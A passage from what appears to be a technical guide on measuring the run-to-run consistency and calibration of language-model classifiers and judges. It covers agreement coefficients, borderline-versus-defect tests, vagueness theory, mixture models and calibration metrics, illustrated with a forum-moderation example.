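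Finding out which items are unstable takes many runs, because a few runs can agree by chance. If an item has a 50% chance of being labeled "yes" on each run, three runs will all agree 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). If the chance is 80%, five runs will all give "yes" 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Ayyagari recommends at least five runs but calculates that after five unanimous ones, the 95% interval for the probability of the other label extends from 0 to about 45%. By the same method, the upper end is about 28% after ten unanimous runs and 7% after 50.

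The share of items that change label at least once is a poor summary, because it grows with the number of runs. In a set of 800 clear and 200 borderline messages, the imaginary model would change its label at least once on about 17% of all 1,000 messages in three runs, 28% in ten runs and 52% in 50 runs. In Ayyagari's main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of 5,000 comparisons, but any two runs disagreed on only 4.9%.

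More runs can also establish an item's majority label, if it has one. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. On the hard tasks, even 50 runs weren't enough. An item with p = 0.5 has no majority label, so no number of runs will settle it.

### Confidence intervals

The usual way to get a confidence interval is to resample the items, a method called the bootstrap. The evaluator draws items at random from each stratum, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original stratum, keeping all the runs of an item together. The evaluator then recalculates the statistic, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual labels as if they were independent would generally make the interval too narrow, because ten labels for one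 message provide information about only that message.

If the items come in groups, such as messages from the same thread, the evaluator should resample the groups first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* resamples its 53 groups, then the cases within each, and does this 2,000 times.

The number of items usually limits precision more than the number of runs. One of Yagubyan's models had an average flip rate of 13.3%, with an interval from 7.7% to 19.4%. The interval was wide because there were only 29 tasks, even though each was run 50 times. Ayyagari found something similar when using Gemini's verdicts to rank ten models on 500 prompts. Uncertainty from the choice of prompts left six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking statistically indistinguishable, and including the variation between runs didn't change that number.

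### Agreement coefficients

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two judges who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items even if they labelled at random, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Agreement coefficients correct for this with the formula (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two runs each label 20% of messages abusive, Pₑ is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a coefficient of 0.69.

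The main coefficients differ in how they define chance agreement and what data they accept. The table draws largely on *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing between them.

| Coefficient | Basis for chance agreement | What speaks for it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge's own label shares | Familiar, and allows for two judges who use the labels at different rates | Only two judges |
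| Fleiss' kappa | Label shares pooled over all judges | Handles many judges or runs | Needs the same number of labels for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, expressed as expected disagreement | Handles missing labels and ordered scales | More complex, and depends on how the user scores near misses |
| Gwet's AC1 | For two labels, 2q(1 − q), where q is one label's pooled share | Stays stable when one label dominates | Less widely used |

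Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha suit a repeat test best, because runs of one model are interchangeable and no run has its own tendency to favour certain labels. The two give almost identical values when the labels are unordered and none are missing. Alpha is better when the evaluator wants to leave out unreadable outputs.

Alpha also has the advantage on rating scales because it can give small differences less weight than large ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate answers ten times each on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Depending on the model, between about 40% and 80% of ratings matched the model's most frequent rating for that answer. This measure treats a 7 and an 8 as no closer than a 2 and a 9.

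When an item can have several labels, the evaluator can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Sharma and colleagues did this for patterns of distorted thinking, such as assuming the worst, in messages people wrote to therapists. Average Fleiss' kappa over five runs ranged from 0.52 for GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.78 for GPT-4 at 0.5.

### One classifier, many coefficients

Every coefficient in the table depends on which items are in the test. The imaginary model's label probabilities are the same in each row below, and only the mix of 1,000 messages changes.

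| Borderline | Clearly abusive | Clearly acceptable | Pair disagreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 475 | 475 | 4.4% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 400 | 400 | 11.6% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 600 | 200 | 200 | 30.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 10 | 940 | 4.4% | 0.48 | 0.95 |

For the second row, pair disagreement is 0.8 × 0.0198 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.116, so observed agreement is 0.884. Half of all labels are "abusive", so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.884 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.77. Raising the number of borderline messages from 50 to 600 lowers kappa from 0.91 to 0.38, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A kappa published without the item mix therefore can't be compared with one from another test.

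The last row has as many borderline messages as the top row and the same pair disagreement, but kappa is only 0.48 because few of the clear messages are abusive. This effect can be extreme. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had the same five judges label several collections of prompts. In four collections, more than 99% of the prompts got the same label, and kappa was close to zero even though the judges almost never disagreed. Kappa was high on more mixed collections. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people scoring AI models agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. When all the labels are identical, the formula in fact divides zero by zero.

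Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if the judges had assigned every label at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a population whose members are nearly all alike.

The algebra of a repeat test helps explain both positions. With two labels and many items, kappa is the variance of the label probabilities across items divided by the total variance of the labels, so it measures how well a single run distinguishes the items. If every item had a label probability of 0.9, two runs would agree 82% of the time, but kappa would be 0 because the items don't differ. Someone who wants to know how often a re-run would change a label needs pair disagreement. AC1 comes closer to that than kappa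 does when one label is rare, but the first three rows show that it still depends on the share of borderline items. Within a borderline stratum, kappa will be low almost by definition, so pair disagreement is the better figure to report.

### The "Rating Roulette" study

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested how consistently three open-weight language models judge text. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged the same items three times, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.6.

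There were three tasks. On SummaC, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. On SummEval, they rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On MT-Bench, they compared two chatbots' conversations and picked a winner or declared a tie. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha for the tasks with a single verdict:

| Model | SummaC | MT-Bench |
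|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On SummEval, consistency depended on which quality the models were rating. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low alphas on fluency. On SummaC, giving the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step made almost no difference. Increasing the number of runs also made almost no difference, as expected, because extra runs make alpha more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it.

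The coefficients are easier to understand as disagreement rates. With two labels, expected disagreement can't exceed 50%, so an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs differed on at most 11% of items. For Llama's 0.33, the maximum is 34%. Agreement across all three runs is a stricter standard than agreement between two. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items. If all the remaining items split two to one, two runs would disagree on about 26% of all items. The rate would be higher if some items got three different verdicts.

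Haldar and Hockenmaier also argue, on weak evidence, that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate. On SummaC, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each of the two labels) fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen 3, but no drop was larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, a more convincing difference.

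Later studies found much higher repeatability. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored model answers three times at temperature 0, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. *Reliability without Validity* reports repeat-run alphas of 0.93 to 0.99 on the MT-Bench benchmark and 0.84 to 0.98 on JudgeBench. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from the coefficients because the studies also differ in their settings and items. Even Qwen 3 8B, with an alpha of 0.99 on MT-Bench, changed its verdict on 19% of items when the two answers swapped places.

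### Omega and the number of runs

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty recommend a different statistic, McDonald's omega, which comes from psychological testing. It measures internal consistency, or how far a set of measurements reflects one underlying quantity. Factor analysis estimates each run's loading, λ, which is how strongly that run's results follow that quantity. If the errors in different runs are unrelated, omega is (Σλ)²/((Σλ)² + Σθ), where θ is each run's error variance.

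Three small open-weight models each chose the best of five answers to 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. Omega was 1 at temperature 0, where the outputs were identical, and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other temperatures. It didn't always fall as the temperature rose. For Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, it was 0.66 at a temperature of 0.25 and 0.71 at 1.

Omega has two drawbacks for a repeat test of labels. Factor analysis works on numbers, so the evaluator has to code answers A to E as numbers even though their order means nothing. Omega also describes the combined result of all the runs, not a single run, so it rises as the evaluator adds runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.5, omega is 0.75 for three runs, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100. Omega can therefore be very high even when single runs vary noticeably. On a simpler task, marking answers correct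 or incorrect, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty got an omega of about 0.99 for each judge, but the accuracy score the judges produced still varied by up to 1% in either direction between runs.

### Conventional cut-offs

Haldar and Hockenmaier compare their results with 0.80, which they call the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. Others use different cutoffs. Landis and Koch, whose scale is widely used, label kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a threshold of 0.667 for alpha, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty apply a scale to omega on which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable".

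On the Landis and Koch scale, the imaginary model's agreement is almost perfect with 50 borderline messages in 1,000, substantial with 200 and only fair with 600. When the clear messages are evenly split, it reaches 0.80 as long as no more than about 167 of the 1,000 are borderline. Anyone could therefore make the model pass by adding easy messages to the test. James cites Wong and colleagues, who reject fixed thresholds as too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and propose benchmarks based on replication instead.

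A kappa cut-off of 0.80 allows very different amounts of disagreement, depending on how often the classifier uses each label. If it uses two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.80 means that two runs disagree on 10% of items. If one of the two labels makes up only 5% of the total, the same kappa means that they disagree on 1.9%. A pass mark that reflects how serious errors are therefore has to start from the disagreement rate in each stratum.

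## How to tell borderline variation from a defect

Two classifiers can have the same disagreement rate for different reasons. Variation may simply reflect a category with unclear boundaries if a classifier changes its label only on messages that also divide competent moderators, but a classifier that changes its label on obvious threats has a defect. The boundary-concentration test distinguishes these cases by plotting each item's pair disagreement against how borderline the item is. How borderline an item is must be measured without using the classifier.

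### Measuring how borderline an item is

Split human votes are the most common measure of whether an item is borderline, but a small panel misses many borderline items. If 80% of competent judges would call a message abusive, three judges will all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the message will look clear. Ten judges would all agree only 11% of the time. Judges' careless mistakes also make clear messages look borderline.

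Judges can rate each item's typicality, meaning how good an example of the category it is, instead of voting yes or no. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) compared such ratings with separate yes-or-no answers for 482 items in 17 everyday categories. The share of "yes" answers rose with typicality along an S-shaped curve, from close to 0 to close to 1, and the borderline items are those on the steep part.

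An evaluator can also build a controlled series, in which one feature changes step by step. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) illustrates the expected result with the word "tall", whose cut-off varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Someone 180 cm tall would count as tall half the time, and someone 190 cm tall 98% of the time. Two independent judgments would therefore disagree 50% of the time at 180 cm but only about 4% of the time at 190 cm. *VAQUUM* (2025) applies the idea to words such as "many" and "few", using images with a known number of objects and human ratings of how well each statement fits.

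### Four patterns

Suppose the forum writes seven versions of one message, from friendly (1) to openly threatening (7). Moderators vote on each version, and four classifiers label each one 100 times. The invented figures show the percentage of "abusive" labels.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| Classifier A | 0 | 3 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 97 | 100 |
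| Classifier B | 15 | 18 | 32 | 50 | 68 | 82 | 85 |
| Classifier C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Classifier D | 0 | 3 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 97 | 100 |

Classifier A's variation is concentrated at the boundary. Its pair disagreement is 50% on version 4 and zero at both ends. This pattern fits borderline variation, although that much variation may still be too much for a use such as banning people.

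Classifier B also varies on clear items. Two runs disagree about 26% of the time on a friendly message and just as often on an open threat, which no reading of the forum's rule could justify. The evaluator should read the raw outputs for truncated replies, missing context or faulty reasoning, and check that the items really are clear.

Classifier C has a sharp but misplaced boundary. It never changes its label for a given version, so a plot of disagreement alone would make it look perfect. But it accepts version 6, which 95% of moderators find abusive, so the evaluator also needs to plot the label shares. A sharp boundary between versions 4 and 5 would be no cause for concern.

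Classifier D has the same label shares as A, but its boundary moves between runs. It labels all seven versions in one request and switches labels only once in each run, sometimes after version 2 and sometimes after version 5. This is visible only if you plot each run separately. A moving boundary can also make totals vary more. The forum's daily totals in the earlier example varied by only about five because its 100 borderline messages changed label independently. If one boundary moved for all of them at once, the total could change by dozens.

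A boundary can move in this way only if the items in a run share something, such as a single request, a version of the instructions or a version of the model. When each message has its own request, the model randomly chooses tokens separately for each.

### What the test finds in language models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran a version of this test on 14 tasks from political science, such as spotting moral rhetoric in speeches. They separately labelled 100 texts per task using the same written instructions. Seven open-weight models then labelled each text ten times at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed at least once.

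| Model | Texts on which the three people agreed | Texts on which they split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The first three models varied much more on the texts that divided people than on the others. Mistral 7B, like classifier B, varied almost as much on the texts that didn't divide people as on those that did. It also agreed least with the human coders. The remaining three models hardly varied at all, so there was little variation to compare between the two groups of texts.

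Nakamura and colleagues also varied the instructions, making 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six components. They then calculated each text's pair disagreement across the versions. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the average for Gemma 3 27B was 0.06 on texts where people agreed and 0.16 where they split. Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same figures. Both models gave almost identical labels on repeat runs with fixed instructions, so those runs alone would have missed this sensitivity to wording. The boundary-concentration test is therefore worth running on set-up sensitivity as well as on repeat runs. Mistral 7B again showed no concentration, with 0.19 where people agreed and 0.17 where they split.

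The 11.2% for GPT-OSS doesn't prove that the model has a defect on clear texts. Because there were only three coders, some of the texts they agreed on were probably borderline, and the measure counts one differing label in ten the same as an even split.

### Why the classifier can't pick its own borderline items

The test becomes circular if the evaluator defines borderline items as those where the classifier's answers vary. Classifier B's label changes on open threats would then count as borderline variation, and every classifier would pass. The earlier example has this problem because it sorts tasks into "easy" and "hard" by the models' own flip rates.

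Some research tools use the same kind of definition for other purposes. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes "data maps", which use a model's behaviour during training to identify ambiguous training examples. Training on those examples can help a model handle unfamiliar data, but a data map can't show whether the ambiguity lies in the examples or in the model.

Disagreement between different models is a better guide. Nakamura and colleagues found that their 13 models disagreed with one another far more on texts the human coders also disagreed on, and they suggest using this disagreement to choose texts for people to review. That is a sensible way to search a large collection, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so people should still decide which items are borderline.

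Circularity can also arise after the test, when an evaluator sees a supposedly clear message change label, rereads it and decides it was borderline all along. A fairer check is to send the message to new judges, mixed with messages whose labels stayed the same, without telling them which labels changed.

### What counts as an error

A classifier's label may differ from the reference label because the classifier is wrong, because the reference is wrong, or because both answers are defensible. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports a small pilot in which researchers relabelled 442 items about abortion where GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the dataset's labels. Their new labels differed from the dataset's on 90 of the 205 items they considered borderline (44%), but on only 6 of the other 237 (2.5%). Most of the disagreements on those 237 items therefore look like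 errors by the model, while the dataset's labels were much less certain on the borderline items.

Plank notes that researchers still lack a good theory of what separates an error from a hard case. It helps to ask what, if anything, would settle the case.

Sometimes a missing fact would settle how to label a borderline case. For the "genius" message, the forum's records might show whether the two users are friends. The evaluator can give this fact to both the moderators and the classifier and see whether their labels converge. If they do, the earlier variation came from missing information, and the remedy is to supply it. If the fact is unavailable, the classifier should give a probability or abstain.

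Sometimes a rule settles the case. Under the forum's rule, labeling "I felt like such an idiot in that meeting" as "abusive" is an error, even if some moderators do it. A new rule can also settle cases that were open, as the criteria for planets that astronomers adopted in 2006 did for Pluto.

Nakamura and colleagues tested clearer rules on one task, deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. With the rewritten instructions, agreement among the three human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The coders had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, which may have contributed to the improvement.

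In other cases, usage doesn't settle the answer. People who know all about chess still disagree about whether it is a sport. Hampton points out that a 60–40 split among judges can arise in two ways. Each judge may be unsure and say "yes" with probability 0.6, or 60% may firmly believe one answer and 40% the other. Asking the same judges again helps separate these explanations. Both seem to play a part, because in McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 experiment people changed some of their own answers but differed from one another more often.

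### Does a vague word have a sharp boundary?

Philosophers have long disputed whether an open case has a right answer. On the semantic view, vague words have open meanings. "Tall" clearly applies to some heights and clearly doesn't to others, and in between a competent speaker may go either way. Timothy Williamson defends the rival view, epistemicism, on which "tall" has an exact cut-off that nobody knows.

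Epistemicism offers a simple answer to the paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. If there is a sharp boundary, one of the steps is false, even though we can't tell which.

Hampton objects that nothing could have attached a word like "tall" to one exact height. If Scots and New Zealanders use the word differently, then either one group is systematically wrong or each has its own cut-off. The same choice arises for smaller and smaller groups, until every speaker has a private cut-off. Égré thinks the best account combines the two views, since someone who calls a person tall may be uncertain about both the person's height and where the cut-off lies.

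A classifier's score depends on whether the evaluator accepts either label on a borderline message. Take the forum's earlier example of 200 clear violations, 700 harmless messages and 100 borderline ones with a label probability of 0.5, and suppose the classifier labels every clear message correctly. If either label is permissible on a borderline message, its accuracy is 100%. If each borderline message has one right label, a run gets about half of them wrong, so its expected accuracy is 95%, which the evaluator can work out without knowing the right labels. More generally, if every message has one right label, then whenever two runs label a message differently, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the pair disagreement.

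The semantic and epistemic views also differ on whether the forum has a true rate of abuse. Nakamura and colleagues calculate bounds instead of choosing a label for each ambiguous text. Here, the rate is 20% if all the borderline messages are acceptable and 30% if all are abusive. Every figure in that range may be defensible on the semantic view, whereas only one is correct on the epistemic view. The range is worth reporting on either view, because it contains the correct figure if there is one.

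Even the permissive view rules out some combinations of labels. Under one version of it, supervaluation, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line. No acceptable line makes a mild insult abusive but not a harsher version of the same insult. No acceptable line separates two identical messages in identical circumstances, either. An evaluator can include such pairs in the test and count inconsistent labels as errors. People rarely reverse the order when they see both items together. In an experiment Hampton cites, people judging pairs of colours between blue and purple broke the order only eight times in nearly 6,000 trials.

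### A shifted threshold or a changed criterion

If a classifier's boundary moves, the evaluator needs to know whether the threshold shifted or the criterion changed. A shifted threshold means the classifier requires more or less of the same thing, while a changed criterion means it detects something else. For example, a classifier that detects rude words ranks "This damn printer is a piece of trash" closer to abuse than "Nobody here would miss you", but one that detects hostility towards a user ranks them the other way round. Moving the threshold can change either message's label, but it can't reverse their order.

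An evaluator can first check which way the labels change. If new instructions only make a classifier stricter, nearly all the changes will be from "acceptable" to "abusive". If 21 messages change in one direction and 19 in the other, a difference in strictness can't be the main explanation. The evaluator should then repeat the test under both sets of instructions, because random variation tends to affect different messages each time, while a changed criterion keeps affecting the same ones.

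New versions of a model often shift the threshold. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) examined five version changes among language models that score essays. All five changed how severely the models scored, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three kinds of change in models that score research proposals. A uniform shift in severity preserves the order of the proposals, so recalibration can correct it. A change in how the model weighs its criteria alters the order, so the proposals need new scores. If the model can no longer distinguish between proposals, its scores are unusable.

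Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed. A uniform shift wouldn't cause that, although some of it was probably random variation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so a repeat test would have made its scores look extremely reliable, even though its written comments differed from one proposal to the next.

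### A model that separates the two

*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) presents a statistical method that uses yes-or-no answers to distinguish thresholds from criteria. For a given person and item, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−α(β − θ))), where β is how well the item meets the criterion, θ is the person's threshold, and α is how steeply the probability rises as β passes θ. When β equals θ, the probability is one half.

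The method assumes that people belong to hidden groups. Each group has its own α and its own β for every item, so the groups can rank the items differently. Within a group, people differ only in their thresholds. The method infers the groups from the pattern of answers, so no one's criterion needs to be known in advance.

In data on which activities count as sports, one group placed hiking at −1.25 and darts at 0.38, while the other placed hiking at 0.45 and darts at −0.95. The table uses these positions and a steepness of 2, chosen for illustration.

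| | Chance of calling hiking a sport | Chance of calling darts a sport |
|---|---|---|
| First group, threshold 0 | 8% | 68% |
| First group, threshold 0.5 | 3% | 44% |
| Second group, threshold 0 | 71% | 13% |

Raising the threshold makes both answers less likely but leaves darts ahead of hiking. Switching from the first group to the second puts hiking ahead. The second group seems to care more about physical effort, and the first about rules and competition.

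More groups always allow a closer fit, so Verheyen and Storms chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra complexity. Lower values are better. For sports, the BIC was 3,531 with one group, 3,290 with two and 3,413 with three, so two groups were best. For fruits, one group was best. Five of the eight categories that 250 students judged needed more than one group.

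### People who change their own criterion

Psychologists had usually assumed that when one person answers differently on two occasions, only the person's threshold has moved. Verheyen, White and Égré tested this in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019) by asking 60 psychology students to judge whether 132 items belonged to given categories, in two sessions about a month apart. Three categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were based on a particular purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Most items were borderline, and the students could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown".

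On average, the students changed 16% of their answers in the ordinary categories and 19% in the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only eight items got the same answer from every student in both sessions. All eight were clear members of their categories, such as goldfish for fish and hammer for tools, which fits the idea that answers vary mostly on borderline items.

The researchers then fitted the mixture model to these answers together with those of about 250 people from earlier studies. They treated each student's two sessions as if they came from different people and checked whether the model assigned both to the same group. For 73% of the students, the two sessions were in different groups for at least one of the six categories. This suggests that people sometimes return to a question with a different idea of what the category requires.

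The 73% figure is high partly because each student had six chances to change. There were 67 changes across 360 pairs of sessions, or about 19%. If every student had an independent 19% chance of changing in each category, about 71% would change at least once. Verheyen and colleagues say their figures probably overstate how common such changes are, because they chose categories for which earlier studies had found two groups. Some apparent changes could also come from the model assigning a session to the wrong group, although students who changed usually had a high probability of belonging to a group in one session and a low probability in the other.

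### Running the same analysis on a classifier

To apply the mixture model to a classifier, the evaluator builds a table with one row per set-up and one column per item. Each row replaces one person's answers and might hold the labels from one version of the instructions, one version of the model, or one request containing all the items. Nakamura and colleagues used 64 prompts and 100 texts for each task, which would produce a table of this shape for each model. Repeat runs that send each item in a separate request are less suitable, because each request may lead to a different line of reasoning and nothing links the labels in a row.

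Most of the items should be borderline, with a few clear ones at each end, because items that always get the same label don't help determine the order. Verheyen and colleagues used 20 to 24 items per category. They also needed several hundred sets of answers to estimate the groups well, so a few prompts won't be enough.

The evaluator fits the model with one, two and three groups and compares the BIC values. If one group is enough, differences in threshold and random variation can explain the changes in labels. If two groups fit better, the evaluator can run every set-up twice and count how often its two rows are assigned to different groups. To estimate how many of these switches are false alarms, the evaluator can simulate labels from the fitted model with each set-up's group held fixed, then repeat the count.

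A simpler model may be enough if the only concern is small changes of wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a related model to the ratings that seven language models gave under an original prompt and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. In their model, each version has its own thresholds and steepness, but an item's quality value is the same across versions. The model can show that a version is stricter or distinguishes less well between items. But it can't represent a changed criterion, because it allows only one underlying order of the items.

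If the mixture model finds two groups, the evaluator should look at the items whose positions differ most between them. Suppose the message closest to abuse is the printer message in one group of prompts and "Nobody here would miss you" in the other. The first group is probably responding to rude words rather than hostility towards a user, so the forum should rewrite those prompts. Adjusting the threshold would not correct the order of the messages.

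## Whether the share of runs giving a label is a trustworthy probability

The forum's language model labels the "genius" message "abusive" in 60 of 100 runs. The forum could use that share, for instance, to decide which messages a moderator reads first, but this makes sense only if messages with a higher share are more likely to be abusive. To treat the 60% as a probability, the forum also needs about 60% of the messages with that share to be abusive.

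### When variation carries information

Variation between runs is informative if abusive messages are labeled "abusive" in a larger share of runs than acceptable ones. Suppose 30% of a set of messages are abusive. Model 1 labels each abusive message "abusive" in 70% of runs and each acceptable message "abusive" in 30%. Model 2 ignores the text and labels every message "abusive" in 30% of runs. Two runs of either model disagree on 42% of messages, so the models can't be distinguished by their disagreement rates. But with enough runs, model 1's shares separate the abusive messages from the acceptable ones, which model 2's shares can't do because they don't depend on the text.

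Real models fall somewhere in between. The language models described in the last section change their labels mostly on texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the study that tested them, also compared 13 models with a human coder whose labels the researchers had set aside. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the average match was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. For models of this kind, a label that changes between runs is a reasonable sign that a person might choose a different one.

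### Measuring calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the items into bins by their probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total number, c_b is the bin's average probability and a_b is the share of its items that are truly "abusive". Many studies instead use the probability of the favoured label and count how often that label is right. An ECE of 0 means that probabilities and frequencies match in every bin.

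A low ECE doesn't show that the probabilities are useful. Model 2 gives every message a share of 0.3, and 30% of the messages are abusive, so its ECE is 0. Model 1 has an ECE of 0.30, because all the messages with a share of 0.7 are abusive and none of those with a share of 0.3 are.

The Brier score measures both how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies and how well they separate abusive messages from the rest. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the message is abusive and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, so model 1, which uses the text, does better at 0.09 than model 2 at 0.21. An evaluator should report both the Brier score and the ECE, because model 1's ECE shows that its shares need correcting before they are used as probabilities.

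Small samples inflate both measures. With 200 items spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Too few runs have a similar effect, because the share is then a noisy estimate of the label probability. If an item's label has probability p, estimating p from B runs adds p(1 − p)/B to the item's expected Brier score, or 0.021 when p = 0.7 and B = 10.

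### Naming the target

Calibration is always measured against a specific target. For the share of runs giving a label, that target might be the true label, the label from another run, or the distribution of human votes.

The share of runs giving a label is, almost by definition, a calibrated probability that another run will give the same label. If a model labels each message in a group "abusive" in 60% of runs, the next run will label about 60% of the group "abusive". A good match shows that the evaluator did enough runs under stable conditions, but it isn't evidence that the labels are right.

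Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give an example in which 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error if that label counts as the truth, but 100% is far too high as an estimate of how many people would choose it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between recovering the true label despite annotators' mistakes and matching a given distribution of votes.

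The right target depends on the use. The forum needs the probability of the majority verdict if it follows the majority of its moderators, and the vote share if it wants to know how many users would object to a message. The choice can change the result considerably. In the study of tweets by Reiter and colleagues, the ECE of stated confidence for offensive language was 0.16 against the human majority, 0.22 against a single annotator, and lower still against the models' own other labels.

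### A calibrated 0.7

Suppose a language model labels each of 100 messages "abusive" in 70% of runs, and 70 of the messages really are abusive. The share of runs is then calibrated to the true labels. Two runs disagree on a given message with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A single run is also expected to get 42 of the 100 messages wrong, because on average it labels 30% of the 70 abusive messages "acceptable" (21 errors) and 70% of the 30 acceptable messages "abusive" (another 21). Labelling all 100 messages "abusive" would produce only 30 errors.

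A system can therefore report 0.7 and still label consistently if it estimates the probability from many runs, stores it, and applies a fixed rule such as "abusive if the probability is at least 0.5". Every message in this group then gets the same label each time, and moderators can see that about three in ten of these labels are wrong. The forum could also require a higher probability for bans than for warnings, which it couldn't do with the label alone.

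A different classifier might report no probability and label all 100 messages "abusive" in every run, yet be wrong about 30 of them.

| Method | Pair disagreement | Error rate | Implied or reported probability | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per message | 42% | 42% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Fixed rule, with the probability reported | 0% | 30% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| "Abusive" in every run | 0% | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

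The probability in the first row is the share of many runs that give the label. The two methods with no disagreement make the same decisions, but the user gets different information from each about the 30 errors. An evaluator needs true labels to discover that difference.

### When disagreement equals error

Disagreement and single-run error were both 42% in the first row. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that the two are equal whenever the shares are calibrated. They studied image classifiers whose training involves chance, for example in the network's random starting values. A trained network always gives the same image the same label, so the "runs" here are separately trained networks, which together form an ensemble.

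The proof for two labels, "yes" and "no", starts by grouping the items according to q, the share of networks that label them "yes". Within one group:

1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q).
2. If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction q of the items are truly "yes". A randomly chosen network gets each of these wrong with probability 1 − q.
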